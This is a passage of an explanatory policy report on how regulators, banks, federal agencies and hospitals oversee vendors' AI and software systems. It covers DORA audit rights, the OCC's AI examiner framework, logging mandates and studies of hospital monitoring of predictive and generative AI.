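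Crash counts are probably more complete for automated driving than for driver assistance, because automated vehicles record and transmit a lot of data and companies can usually report crashes quickly and in detail. The counts also include much smaller crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a comparison with human drivers, notes that the order requires reports on crashes far too minor for the police. It kept 2,450 of 3,773 filings after removing those that did not fit, such as crashes in car parks and cases where the system was not in use. Differences between the raw totals for robotaxis and driver assistance therefore reflect different reporting rules as well as different technologies.

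Critics want to change what triggers the reporting deadline. Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, argues in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* that manufacturers can avoid the duty to report by not collecting crash data, even while they collect other data to improve their products. It wants any company with the technical ability to monitor its cars to be required to find and report crashes. NHTSA kept its definition of notice, pointing out that notice can come from any source. It also checks police reports, news and complaints for crashes that companies have missed. This is a reasonable answer for fatal crashes, which usually lead to a police report, but the police may not know that the driving system was on.

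NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) recommends requiring new cars with Level 2 systems to automatically notify the manufacturer of any crash it has to report. This seems stronger than a reporting duty that depends on the manufacturer's technical ability. A manufacturer could escape that duty by removing the data link, much as early security standards gave grid companies a reason to avoid network connections. Requiring the link prevents this, but it also obliges private owners to drive cars that report to their maker.

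## Bank rules on overseeing AI vendors

The bank that waited until Thursday for its vendor's notice had accepted the 72-hour term before the agent sent its first payment. Bank regulators try to influence such terms. They want banks to investigate a vendor before signing, obtain certain rights in the contract and check on the vendor afterwards. These steps are legal duties in the EU. US regulators only recommend them, in guidance that examiners consult but cannot enforce on its own and that the regulators are now loosening. Both the EU rules and the US guidance cover suppliers in general, so most evidence about them concerns technology other than AI.

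### What DORA puts into a contract

Articles 28 to 30 of DORA, *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), cover suppliers. Article 28 requires every financial company to keep a register of its contracts for technology services and to mark those that support a "critical or important" function. Article 29 requires the company to consider, before it signs, whether it would depend too heavily on one supplier and how much risk a long chain of subcontractors would add.

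Article 30 lists the contract terms, some of which apply to every technology contract. For example, the vendor must help with an incident, either free or at a price agreed in advance, and the contract must state where the vendor will process data. Stricter terms apply to critical or important functions, which would include a payment agent. For these, the vendor must take part in simulated attacks on the bank's systems and report any development that might materially affect its ability to deliver the agreed service levels. Service levels usually measure speed and availability, so the vendor may not have to report a new model version that is just as fast but easier to trick.

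For these functions, the bank must also be able to monitor the vendor's performance continuously. According to Advisera's text of *Article 30*, this includes "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit" for the bank, its supervisor and anyone the bank appoints. Other contract terms must not limit these rights in practice. A vendor that refuses to grant them cannot lawfully supply the payment agent.

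Supervisors can also inspect the most important suppliers directly. Linklaters' *EU says good quality DORA registers are within reach* notes that the registers help the European Supervisory Authorities decide which suppliers are critical to the whole EU financial system. One of the three authorities then becomes the supplier's lead overseer and can demand documents, inspect premises and make recommendations. A supplier that withholds information faces a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. The overseer cannot order a supplier to change its systems, but as a last resort national supervisors can make banks stop using the service.

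### One audit, from the clause to the findings

Suppose the Dutch bank's contract with the integrator includes the audit right. DORA lets the bank decide in advance, based on the risk, how often it will audit and what it will examine. The bank chooses a full audit every two years and a shorter audit of changes to the agent every year.

The bank's internal audit department requests the shorter audit. It asks how the integrator tests a new model version and who can raise the agent's payment limit. The integrator sends its written procedures and a list of the year's changes. The auditors pick 20 changes and ask for records of the request, test results and approval for each. They also interview an engineer. They find that three updates went live before their test results came back. The integrator promises to start blocking such updates by June, and the bank checks in July that it has.

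An audit like this works well for exposing bad habits, but it would not have caught the Monday fault, because auditors sample past changes and no one watches the agent between audits. Reading the log once a year under an audit right therefore cannot replace receiving it every few minutes.

The cloud host is harder to audit because the bank's audit right reaches it only through a flow-down. A host with thousands of customers cannot let each of them inspect its systems, since one customer's auditors might see another's data. Article 30, as reproduced by Cyberday, lets the parties agree on "alternative assurance levels" if an audit would affect other clients' rights. The word "unrestricted" still worries some companies. In a question to EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, one company called it "very troublesome" and said it contradicted its national law on communication services.

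The European Commission's technical standard on these contracts permits several ways of using an audit right.

| Method | Who does the work | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's own audit | Its auditors, or a firm it hires | Anything outside the sample or after the visit |
| Pooled audit | One team for several banks with the same vendor | Risks peculiar to one bank's use of the service |
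| Certificate | A certifier the vendor pays | Systems outside the certificate's scope |
| Audit report supplied by the vendor | An auditor the vendor pays | Changes since the period the report covers |

A bank must not rely only on certificates and the vendor's reports over time. It must check that they are current and cover the systems it uses, and it must keep the right to conduct its own audit. For example, a certificate for the host's data centres would not cover a model service that the host launched after the certifier's visit.

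Pooling audits saves a great deal of work. If 40 banks each spend five days a year at the host, the host receives auditors on 200 days. A joint team could stay for 20 days, the equivalent of half a day per bank, and examine far more than any of the banks would have alone. But a mistake by the joint team would mislead all 40 banks.

### When the model changes between reviews

If a bank reviews an AI agent every January and the developer replaces the underlying model every three months, the reviewed version runs for at most a quarter of the year. For the other nine months or more, customers deal with versions the bank has never examined. Steptoe reports that, under the OCC's framework, validating a system at one point in time may be insufficient if its outputs vary or a third party modifies it.

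Integrators often reply that they cannot warn the bank before a developer retunes or retires a model, because they buy access on the developer's standard terms and often hear of changes when everyone else does. Mondaq's *Agentic AI Supply Risk* accepts that a supplier in this position may be unable to guarantee how a model behaves. But the supplier controls how it protects data, what its agents may do and what records they leave. The bank can therefore insist on the records even if it has to give up on advance notice. The article compares the dispute with the early years of cloud computing, when suppliers tried to exclude cloud outages from their responsibility. Customers objected that the supplier had chosen the cloud company and charged for the combined service, and the two sides eventually agreed to share responsibility.

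The bank can also test for changes itself. Every night it could send 200 sample bills to a test copy of the agent that cannot move money. Suppose the agent normally misreads 1% of them, and the bank raises an alarm at eight or more errors. If errors are independent, an agent working normally would set off a false alarm on about one night in 1,000. After an update like Monday's, which sent one payment in ten to the wrong account, the agent would misread about 20 of the 200 bills, and the test would miss the fault on only about one night in 2,000.

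This monitoring requires no audit right, only a test copy that the vendor updates at the same time as the live agent. It catches only problems that the sample bills cover, so some of those bills should contain hidden instructions. Even with a nightly test, the Monday fault would have run until the following night.

### The American guidance and its proposed replacement

The three federal bank regulators, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), issued joint guidance on third parties in June 2023, over the opposition of one Federal Reserve governor (Reg Report, *Guidance for risk management in third party relationships issued by agencies*, 2023). The guidance covers planning, vendor selection, contracts, monitoring and the end of the relationship. It lists 17 considerations for the contract, including a right to audit (Mondaq, *Federal Banking Agencies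 Issue Proposed Updates To Interagency Third-Party Risk Management Guidance*, 2026). Examiners typically assess whether managers can oversee the bank's vendors, and they test whether transactions handled by a vendor complied with the law (ABA Banking Journal, 2023).

On 11 September 2026 the three agencies and the credit union regulator proposed to replace this guidance. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq (2026), the regulators wrote that its detailed examples had created "de facto checklists" and that it implied "an impossible goal of risk elimination, rather than risk management". Banks had learned to follow a process instead of judging which vendors could harm them.

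An agency's criticism of its own work deserves some weight, since examiners see how banks behave. However, the agencies now have a political reason to find fault, because the proposal carries out executive orders on deregulation and financial technology. Their judgement also comes from experience in examinations, not from measurements of how many hours the checklists took.

The proposal would change several things that matter for an AI vendor:

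- Oversight would depend on how much harm a relationship could do and how likely that is, and no longer on whether it supports a "critical activity".
- Supervisors would expect no particular contract terms, even for higher-risk vendors.
- A bank could rely on certificates and on assessments that it shares with other banks, though it would remain accountable.
- A vendor's use of subcontractors would not create a presumption that the bank oversees them directly.

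The last change could matter most for AI because the company that changes the model is often a subcontractor. Under the proposal, the bank would normally depend on its vendor to watch that company. That is reasonable if the vendor supervises its suppliers well, but the integrators in the previous section say they learn of model changes no earlier than the public does. The OCC's November framework, in contrast, draws examiners' attention to AI suppliers hidden behind a bank's vendors. An examiner could reconcile the two by treating a payment agent, but not an office assistant, as higher-risk. However, a bank reading only the proposal might conclude that it can stop asking vendors about their AI suppliers.

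The 2023 guidance stays in effect until the agencies adopt a final replacement, according to National Law Review's *Banking Agencies Propose to Replace the 2023 Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The Federal Reserve and the other agencies extended the public comment deadline by a month, to 16 December.

### What OCC examiners may look for

Federal regulators revised their guidance on models in April 2026 but left out generative and agentic AI because, in the OCC's words, they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC's framework of 4 November, Bulletin 2026-54, covers those systems. Autonomous payment agents fall in the highest of its four illustrative risk tiers, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026).

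Examiners may consider how much access a vendor's own agents have to the bank's systems and data, and whether the bank can see what those agents do. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* adds three contract questions: who is responsible for a model's errors, whether the vendor must give advance notice of material changes, and whether the bank may monitor, test, restrict or end its use of the system. These questions fit the needs of a bank with a hosted agent better than DORA's list does, because DORA has no specific term on model changes.

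The framework also covers records. According to a second article in the National Law Review, a bank should consider keeping enough of them to reconstruct an agent's significant actions, and should be able to preserve both prompts and activity logs. An activity log alone would not be enough in the case of the doctored electrician's bill. Crowell & Moring suggests that banks compare the log with the list of things the agent may do. Under the framework, examiners may treat an action outside the agent's approved purpose as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable, such as when an agent authorized only to pay bills issues a correct refund. The comparison is easy to automate because software can check each entry against the list without understanding why the agent acted.

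The framework mentions kill switches, rate limits and circuit breakers as ways to stop an agent. Circuit breakers halt a system automatically when a measure crosses a threshold. If the vendor hosts the agent, the vendor may control the kill switch, and the bank would then have to wait for the vendor's staff to respond. But the agent needs credentials for the bank's payment system, and the bank can cancel those itself. The bank could also set a circuit breaker in the payment system, for example one that blocks the agent after five payments in an hour to accounts whose names do not match the bill. In the Monday example, ten payments an hour went to the wrong accounts, so this rule would have stopped the agent at about 06:30, two hours before the bank's own alarm. The bank would still need people to handle the payments by hand while the agent was off.

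The framework gives examiners little power to make banks act. Mayer Brown describes its language as largely permissive, about what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. Since 2 November, the OCC and the FDIC have also limited the use of matters requiring attention, the formal findings that require a bank to fix a problem. Examiners can now issue one only for an actual violation of law or an imprudent practice that meets a test of material financial risk. A bank's lack of access to its agent's log would not meet either condition on its own.

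Examiners' questions can still change what a bank does. According to Quartz (2026), which cites Reuters, the OCC and the Federal Reserve now discuss AI in every routine examination. They ask whether a bank has a kill switch and who may step in when a system fails. A bank that has to name those people will notice if it hasn't authorized anyone.

State regulators have taken a similar approach. In October 2025 New York's financial regulator recommended that companies find out whether a vendor's staff use unique, traceable accounts to enter a client's systems, and whether the vendor keeps audit trails (Landrum, 2025, *Update On Managing Risk Related To Third-Party Service Providers*). Records of a remote session would be much less useful if staff shared accounts, because the records would show what happened but not who did it.

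### Small banks and large vendors

Most small US banks run their accounts on software from a few large companies, known as core providers. Regulators complain that these companies sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt banks' oversight of them (Campbell, 2026, *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers*). A bank with 60 employees can ask its core provider for change records, but it has little to offer in return and can hardly threaten to leave, because moving every account to another system is expensive and risky.

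The September proposal would let a bank in this position accept the remaining risk and record why. That would spare the bank an argument it cannot win, but it would not make the vendor more transparent. To address this, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC said in a separate joint statement the same day that they intend to consider a core provider's transparency and contract terms when they decide on supervision and enforcement. National Law Review's *Proposed Interagency Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) describes the two documents as one strategy, with looser expectations for banks and firmer ones for the dominant processors.

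Direct pressure on the vendor probably helps small banks more than a longer list of contract terms they cannot obtain. DORA combines the two approaches. It requires an audit right for critical functions, so a small European bank does not have to win that right in negotiation. A vendor that refuses loses that business with every bank in the EU. The small bank may never have the staff to use the right on its own, but it can join a pooled audit. The American statement, however, is aimed at core providers and would cover AI only where it comes with their software.

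Mayer Brown's advice gives some idea of the liability terms larger banks can obtain. The law firm suggests that for higher-risk uses, the parties may agree that only material breaches of an agent's limits lead to a remedy, while the vendor must still report every action outside those limits. This is good for monitoring because a vendor that owes no damages for a small breach has less reason to hide it. The firm bases its advice on contracts it has negotiated and does not count how many vendors accept such a term. Its clients can afford a large law firm, so their contracts are likely to be better than average.

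Banks' trade groups want lighter reviews of vendors. In May 2026 the Consumer Bankers Association published joint recommendations with an association of small banks and two financial technology groups in *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026). The recommendations followed a discussion that included cloud and generative AI companies, according to ICBA's *Financial Services Industry Outlines Proposed Third-Party Risk Management Reforms* (2026). Shorter reviews save work for both banks and vendors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The FDIC is working on a shared certification scheme called BISDO, but the law firm Clark Hill sees many open questions about it. A common certificate could spare a vendor from answering the same questionnaire hundreds of times, but it could also become a new checklist if examiners come to expect it from everyone.

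### What the trial registers showed

The EU's supplier registers have produced official data on how well financial companies know their vendors. PostTrade 360's *ESAs quality in registers of information under DORA not out of reach* reports that 1,039 companies submitted registers in a voluntary trial that the European Supervisory Authorities ran from April 2024, and that the authorities analysed the 947 that passed the technical checks. EY reports that the registers contained more than 25,000 contracts with roughly 10,000 suppliers.

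Only 6.5% of the registers, about 60, passed all 116 data-quality checks. Half of the others failed fewer than five, according to the authorities' announcement on the website of the EU's banking authority (EBA, 2024). According to Linklaters, 86% of the errors were missing mandatory information.

These results support the regulators' argument that the duty made companies collect information they did not have at hand. A bank that has listed which supplier runs which service can tell within minutes what a failure at one host will affect. But companies took part on a "best efforts" basis, months before the law applied, and most did not submit complete registers, so some of the blanks may reflect haste. The trial tested data entry, and none of the 116 results shows whether a company became better at noticing faults. A register can pass every check even if the bank knows nothing about how its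 AI vendor updates a model.

The register's template also includes the date of the last audit of suppliers that support critical functions, so supervisors could count how often banks use the audit rights that DORA gives them.

Critics object to the amount of work involved. Suppose a small bank sends the same long questionnaire to all 120 of its vendors every year, and each takes 12 hours to chase, read and file. That comes to 1,440 hours, most of one employee's working year. If the bank sent the long questionnaire only to the 15 vendors that handle money or customer data, the work would take 180 hours. The 1,260 hours saved would come to about five hours each working day, enough to review 30 of the agent's alerts at ten minutes each.

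The agencies' admission about checklists makes this plausible, and the new proposal would support a bank that made the change. But monitoring improves only if the bank uses the hours saved on questionnaires to review alerts. The person who files questionnaires may not know how to judge an alert, and a bank under pressure to cut costs could abolish the job and leave the alerts unread.

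## Studies of compliance rules and the monitoring that results

Researchers can measure whether a security rule improves monitoring, for example by counting how many organisations keep the logs it requires or how many later suffer a breach. Much of the evidence comes from US federal agencies and US hospitals. The studies of agencies' logs and hospitals' breaches cover ordinary computer systems. Separate hospital surveys cover AI systems, most of which come from vendors.

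### A logging rule that most agencies missed

In 2020 attackers entered several US agencies' networks through a tampered update from the software vendor SolarWinds. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises how agencies run, responded in August 2021 with memorandum M-21-31. It specified which events agencies had to log, in what format and for how long, and gave them two years to reach the top logging tier.

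*Cybersecurity* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, used documents, questionnaires and interviews from 23 civilian agencies to count how many had done so.

| Tier | Logging requirements met | Deadline | Agencies in August 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, not effective | Not all of the most critical | None | 17 |
| 1, basic | The most critical | August 2022 | 3 |
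| 2, intermediate | The most critical and the intermediate | February 2023 | 0 |
| 3, advanced | All | August 2023 | 3 |

The count shows widespread failure to comply, but it is a poor measure of how much the agencies logged, because an agency stayed at tier 0 until all its systems met the tier 1 requirements. One official said their agency had completed 98% of those requirements and still counted as "not effective".

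Agencies blamed money and storage most often, with 17 citing each. Twelve cited old or complicated technology, and eight cited a shortage of staff. One agency collected seven terabytes of logs a day, kept them for a year, and expected to have to collect 70 terabytes a day to comply. According to Splunk, which sells software for storing and searching logs, the old rule required agencies to keep them for 30 months. At 70 terabytes a day, that agency would have stored about 64,000 terabytes, 25 times what it held before. Another official estimated that the team managing the data would have to triple in size, and a third estimated that compliance would take more than nine years without extra money for contractors. Agencies seeking a larger budget have a reason to estimate high, but the estimates show why keeping logs longer can leave less money for reviewers.

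The three agencies' successes are weak evidence that the rule worked. Officials at the Department of Agriculture and the Small Business Administration credited work that had begun before the memorandum. The National Science Foundation credited close coordination with the vendor of its log-analysis software and a better licence.

Agencies did better with a second requirement from the same period, to install software that watches individual computers for suspicious behaviour. All 23 had started by August 2023, and 16 reported covering at least 80% of their computers, the target for the end of September. CISA had set aside $257 million to help agencies with this software and a related monitoring programme. The better result may be due to that money, the achievable threshold, or the software being easier to install than a logging system. Comparing two rules cannot separate these explanations.

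Inspectors general, the agencies' internal watchdogs, separately rate how well each agency detects and handles incidents. In fiscal year 2022, they gave nine of the 17 tier 0 agencies a rating of effective or better, and the Department of Justice received the highest possible rating. They also rated all six agencies above tier 0 as effective. Agencies with better logging may therefore also handle incidents better, but an agency can have good procedures for responding to an attack and still lack the logs to investigate it.

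### What replaced it

By May 2026, none of the 19 agencies that GAO had told to meet the logging requirements had given it enough evidence to close the recommendation. On 22 May, OMB withdrew the memorandum that set those requirements. In *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026), OMB's director credited the memorandum with improving agencies' basic capabilities, but wrote that keeping vast amounts of log data "without clear utility" had proved neither feasible nor cost-effective for most of them.

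Agencies must now keep their logs immediately searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. Instead of a long list of log types, OMB names 11 things agencies must be able to do with their logs, such as establish which account performed an operation and how much data an incident affected. It also measures the percentage of an agency's systems at each level, so an agency with 98 compliant systems out of 100 would now report 98% instead of failure. The weakest element of each system still determines that system's level.

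The new rule has an inconsistency that could weaken it. Its baseline requires six months of searchable logs, but the level that agencies have to reach by July 2027 requires only three. Only the next level up requires six months, and it has no deadline. An agency could therefore report reaching the required level while falling short of the baseline.

Shortening the retention window from 30 months to 12 can also make break-ins harder to trace. If investigators discover an intruder 14 months after the break-in, the agency may already have deleted the first two months of logs, the ones most likely to show how the intruder got in. Under the old rule, the agency should still have had those logs. But few agencies had fully complied with that rule, so the practical loss is probably smaller than it would have been if they had.

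OMB applies the rule to systems that other companies run on an agency's behalf, except for national security systems. The benefits office from the earlier example would probably need to obtain its agent's log and keep it for a year. Its contract alone may not ensure this, because GSA's clause requires the vendor to preserve evidence for only 90 days after an incident. It would be better for the office to collect the entries itself through the interface that the clause requires. If the office suspects a break-in, it must also give its logs to CISA and the FBI on request, which it can do faster with its own copy.

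It is too early to measure results. *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started* (Barmettler, 2026) reports that the deadlines began on 20 August 2026, when CISA published the technical guide that agencies have to follow. Logging plans were due on 18 November, and agencies must reach the lowest level by 18 December. Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* reports that the guide includes a tool for checking whether a logging plan works in practice, including whether the logs are usable and arrive in time. If agencies publish the tool's findings, these will measure monitoring capacity better than the old tiers, because an agency could meet a storage requirement with logs that nobody could search.

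### Do required controls reduce breaches?

The best data on this question come from US health care, where the law requires organisations to disclose breaches and industry surveys record which security products hospitals buy.

Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) studied why some hospitals benefit from security technology and others do not. They followed more than 5,000 US hospitals from 2005 to 2013 and matched them with 938 reported breaches. They used a statistical model to sort the hospitals into two groups based on their characteristics and how their risk of a breach changed over time. "Substantive" adopters change their daily practice when they install a security product. "Symbolic" adopters install products mainly for appearances, and tended to be smaller and older hospitals in smaller health systems. Having more security products did not by itself lead to fewer breaches, and symbolic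 adopters gained little from them. Angst added in an article from Notre Dame's Mendoza College of Business, *Greater IT security does not equal fewer cyberattacks for hospitals, study shows*, that even substantive adopters needed time to benefit.

The finding resembles the US bank regulators' complaint that their guidance had turned into a checklist. However, the researchers inferred from the model which hospitals were symbolic adopters and did not observe staff at work, so some hospitals may be mislabeled. A small hospital might buy a monitoring product sincerely but fail to benefit from it because it has nobody to read the alerts.

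In *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, Kwon and Johnson (2014) studied whether the reason for security spending matters. Using data on 2,386 healthcare organisations from 2005 to 2009, they compared spending before any breach with spending after one. They used a survival model, a method common in medical research, to estimate how soon each organisation would suffer a breach. Spending in advance was associated with fewer breaches and was more cost-effective. Outside pressure weakened this benefit, so voluntary spending appeared to achieve more than spending under pressure.

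This is the most direct evidence for the view that security protects less well when it is required than when an organisation chooses it. However, an organisation that spends early without being told to may also have more careful managers, who could be the reason for its lower breach rate. The model can adjust only for differences recorded in the data.

An earlier paper suggests that a rule's effect depends on how mature an organisation's security already is. In *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance*, Kwon and Johnson (2013) analysed data from 243 hospitals with equations that let security and compliance influence each other. Compliance affected actual security in hospitals with less mature security operations, but not in those with mature ones. A plausible reason is that an experienced security team already does most of what a rule requires, while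 a weak one learns from the rule what to do. The sample is small and the hospitals assessed their own compliance, so the result is better treated as a hypothesis than as a basis for policy.

*Meaningful Healthcare Security* (Kwon and Johnson, 2018) came closer to testing cause and effect. The US government paid hospitals to adopt electronic patient records if they attested that they met certain standards, including some on security. The researchers matched hospitals that attested with similar ones that did not, and compared how breaches changed in each group. Attesting hospitals had fewer breaches by outsiders at first, but the improvement did not continue in the following year. Accidental breaches by their own staff rose in the short term and fell later. The researchers found no link between attestation and malicious breaches by insiders.

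The temporary rise in accidental breaches may mean that the hospitals had become better at noticing them. All these studies count reported breaches, which, like the DORA incident reports, leave out whatever nobody noticed. If two hospitals each suffer ten breaches, and one discovers eight through good monitoring while the other discovers three, the better-monitored hospital looks almost three times as insecure in the statistics. This undercounting could also explain part of the finding that more security products did not reduce breaches.

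### Hospitals that monitor their vendors' AI

If a rule bars a vendor from accessing an AI system, the operator has to do the monitoring. The best available figures on how many operators already do this come from US hospitals. Every year the American Hospital Association asks each hospital's chief executive to have the person who knows most about its health technology fill in a questionnaire. The 2024 questionnaire covered predictive AI, which estimates, for example, a patient's risk of falling or developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The survey did not test the effect of any rule.

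Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) report in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI connected to their patient records. Among hospitals that used predictive AI, 79% evaluated or monitored at least a few of their models after launch, and 58% did so for most or all of them.

Another 18% answered "don't know", and only about 3% reported no monitoring at all. If a hospital's best-informed technology manager does not know whether anyone monitors the sepsis model, the hospital is unlikely to have a working alarm on it, so the true share without monitoring is probably much closer to a fifth than to 3%.

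*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the same questionnaire with a somewhat different group of hospitals and found that 53% monitored most or all of their models. About 47% of hospitals with predictive models checked accuracy, checked for bias and monitored after launch on their own patients for most or all models, and 33% did none of these three to that extent.

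Hospitals differ a good deal. In the table, the figures for monitoring cover only hospitals that use predictive AI.

| Type of hospital | Use predictive AI | Monitor most or all models after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 37% | 38% |
| Part of a health system | 86% | 62% |
| Critical access (small and usually remote) | 50% | 47% |
| Not critical access | 80% | 61% |
| Customer of the largest patient-record vendor | 90% | 63% |
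| Customer of another record vendor | 50% | 49% |

Independent hospitals use predictive AI less than hospitals in health systems do, and those that use it are less likely to check it. If a rule moved monitoring from vendors to operators, independent hospitals would therefore have the least monitoring already in place. A health system can employ one team to check the same model for 20 hospitals, while an independent hospital has to do all the work for its own patients.

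How much hospitals check their predictive AI varies with who built the models and which company supplies their patient-record software. Four fifths of hospitals with predictive AI used models from their record vendor. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* describes an analysis of the 2023 survey in which hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test them locally than those that used the record vendor's. The University of Minnesota, whose researchers led that analysis, also reported less evaluation at hospitals that relied on outside developers. Yet customers of the largest record vendor monitor more than other vendors' customers. Both patterns may have more to do with money than with vendors, because a hospital that can afford to build a model can also afford to check one, and hospitals that are large or belong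 to a system tend to buy from the largest vendor.

Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, found that the share of hospitals that did not know who built their models rose from 1% in 2023 to 17% in 2024. Such a large increase in one year may partly come from a change in how hospitals reported this. If the increase is real, about one hospital in six would not know which company to call when a model starts to behave strangely, or whose update notices to read.

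The surveys share several weaknesses. Hospitals report on their own monitoring, and the question does not define the term, so a yearly look at a spreadsheet counts the same as a daily automatic check. About half the hospitals did not reply, and Huang and colleagues found that these were more often small, rural and independent. The researchers gave more weight to similar hospitals that did reply, but this can't correct for hospitals that ignored the survey because they had nothing good to report. Hospitals in the same chain probably also give the same answers about a shared model. For-profit hospitals reported the most monitoring, 81%, but that figure is based on only 222 hospitals, which may represent far fewer independent decisions.

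### Generative AI spread faster

In the 2025 questionnaire, 77% of the 2,203 hospitals sampled used generative AI, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026). The share using it in a form connected to their patient records rose from 32% in 2024 to 61% in 2025. The most common use was software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes, which 73% of hospitals had. Among hospitals with generative AI, 85% used products from companies other than their record vendor, and only 29% used products they had developed themselves.

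Richwine and colleagues give no figures for monitoring. The 2024 data suggest that hospitals adopted generative AI without first becoming good at monitoring. Among hospitals with predictive models, about 40% of those that monitored most or all of their models already used generative AI, compared with 39% of the rest. Everson and colleagues found a difference only in plans, with 39% of the hospitals that monitored most or all of their models intending to adopt generative AI within a year, compared with 18% of the others. Careful hospitals may have taken longer to decide.

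Checking a drafted note is also harder than checking a risk score. A hospital can compare a sepsis prediction with what happened to the patient, but somebody checking a note has to compare it with the conversation, using a recording or a doctor's memory. If the vendor deletes the recordings to protect patients' privacy and the hospital keeps no copy, neither can later find out whether the software left out a symptom.

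### Why nobody takes charge

*Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (Owens, Griffen and Damaraju, 2025) reports on interviews with 21 clinicians, computer scientists, and legal and policy experts. Nearly all knew that models get worse when patients, treatments or equipment change, yet the researchers found no well-resourced and structured plan for maintaining AI, even at large academic hospitals. A chief medical informatics officer recalled that about five years earlier nobody at their hospital had monitored anything, so they began by checking the model once a year. Another participant described a laboratory computer system, apparently without AI, that produced wrong results for six months until a researcher noticed that the data made no sense.

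The researchers argue that a hospital can benefit from ignorance, because courts do not always hold an institution liable for harm it never knew about, while a hospital that installs an alarm creates evidence against itself whenever it is slow to respond. A legal duty to monitor could change this incentive, because having no records would itself be a violation. The interviews support the claim that people see such an incentive, but cannot show how many hospitals act on it. Most participants came from universities and the researchers' own contacts, so the sample also provides little evidence about small community hospitals.

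Vendors often have no plan for monitoring either. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration included a plan for monitoring after launch. In *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, another interview study, most participants wanted vendors and hospitals to share the responsibility, and several gave hospitals the larger part. One objected to letting vendors "mark their own homework". Two thought hospitals should be compensated, for example with a discount, for giving performance data to a private company.

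*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of studies on AI in clinical use, found that monitoring led to action more often when hospitals had an assigned owner, a route for escalating problems and a way to correct the model. Similarly, the breach studies found that buying a security product was not enough on its own.

### Too few patients to notice

Even a well-organised small hospital may miss a fault because it has too few patients. Suppose a sepsis model normally flags 80% of the patients who develop sepsis, and a faulty update reduces this to 60%. A small hospital with 20 sepsis patients a year decides to raise an alarm if the model flags 12 or fewer of them. After a year, it has a 58% chance of noticing the fault. If the model works normally, the chance of a false alarm is about 3%.

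Suppose the vendor receives results from 50 such hospitals, which together have about 83 sepsis patients a month. If it raises an alarm when the model flags 59 or fewer of them, it has about the same chance of a false alarm as the hospital does, but a 98% chance of noticing the fault within one month.

| Who monitors | Patients compared | Time needed | Chance of noticing the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
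| One small hospital | 20 | One year | 58% |
| Vendor with results from 50 hospitals | 83 | One month | 98% |

The vendor's advantage disappears if the fault affects only one hospital, for example because that hospital has changed its laboratory equipment. In the pooled figures, data from the other 49 hospitals would mask the problem. The two kinds of monitoring detect different faults, so both are useful.

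A privacy rule that forbids sending patient records to the vendor would still allow the pooled check, but a rule that forbids all data transfers to the vendor would end it. Each month, the vendor needs only two numbers from each hospital: how many patients developed sepsis and how many of them the model had flagged. The hospital can count both from its own records without sending names or charts. Very small counts can still identify someone in a small town, so the hospital might report every three months instead, or send its figures through a group of hospitals that adds them together.

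### Sorting the evidence by strength

The studies support conclusions of very different strength, and those on AI are not the strongest.

| Question | Main evidence | What kind of evidence it is | AI systems? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a logging mandate make agencies keep logs? | GAO's count of 23 agencies | Official count, with no comparison group | No |
| Does attesting to security standards reduce breaches? | Kwon and Johnson (2018) | Matched comparison over time, the closest to causal | No |
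| Does voluntary spending work better than required spending? | Kwon and Johnson (2014) | Correlation over time | No |
| Does adopting security in name only weaken it? | Angst and colleagues | Correlation, with groups inferred by a model | No |
| Which hospitals monitor vendors' AI? | Chang and colleagues; Everson and colleagues | Hospitals' descriptions of themselves | Yes |
| Why does monitoring lapse? | Owens and colleagues; the radiologists' interviews | Expert opinion | Yes |

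None of these studies compares the monitoring of AI systems before and after a rule changed the vendor's access. The clearest case of a rule leading to disconnection involved connected cars in Massachusetts, not AI systems, and only two companies.

The annual hospital survey could provide a better test. If one state began to require hospitals to monitor vendors' models, or restricted the data vendors could receive, researchers could compare the change in monitoring there with the change in similar states without the rule. The survey would have to cover how often a hospital checks each model, who receives the alerts and how long the last fault went unnoticed. The time a fault goes unnoticed would be especially useful because, unlike a count of reported breaches, it usually falls when monitoring improves.
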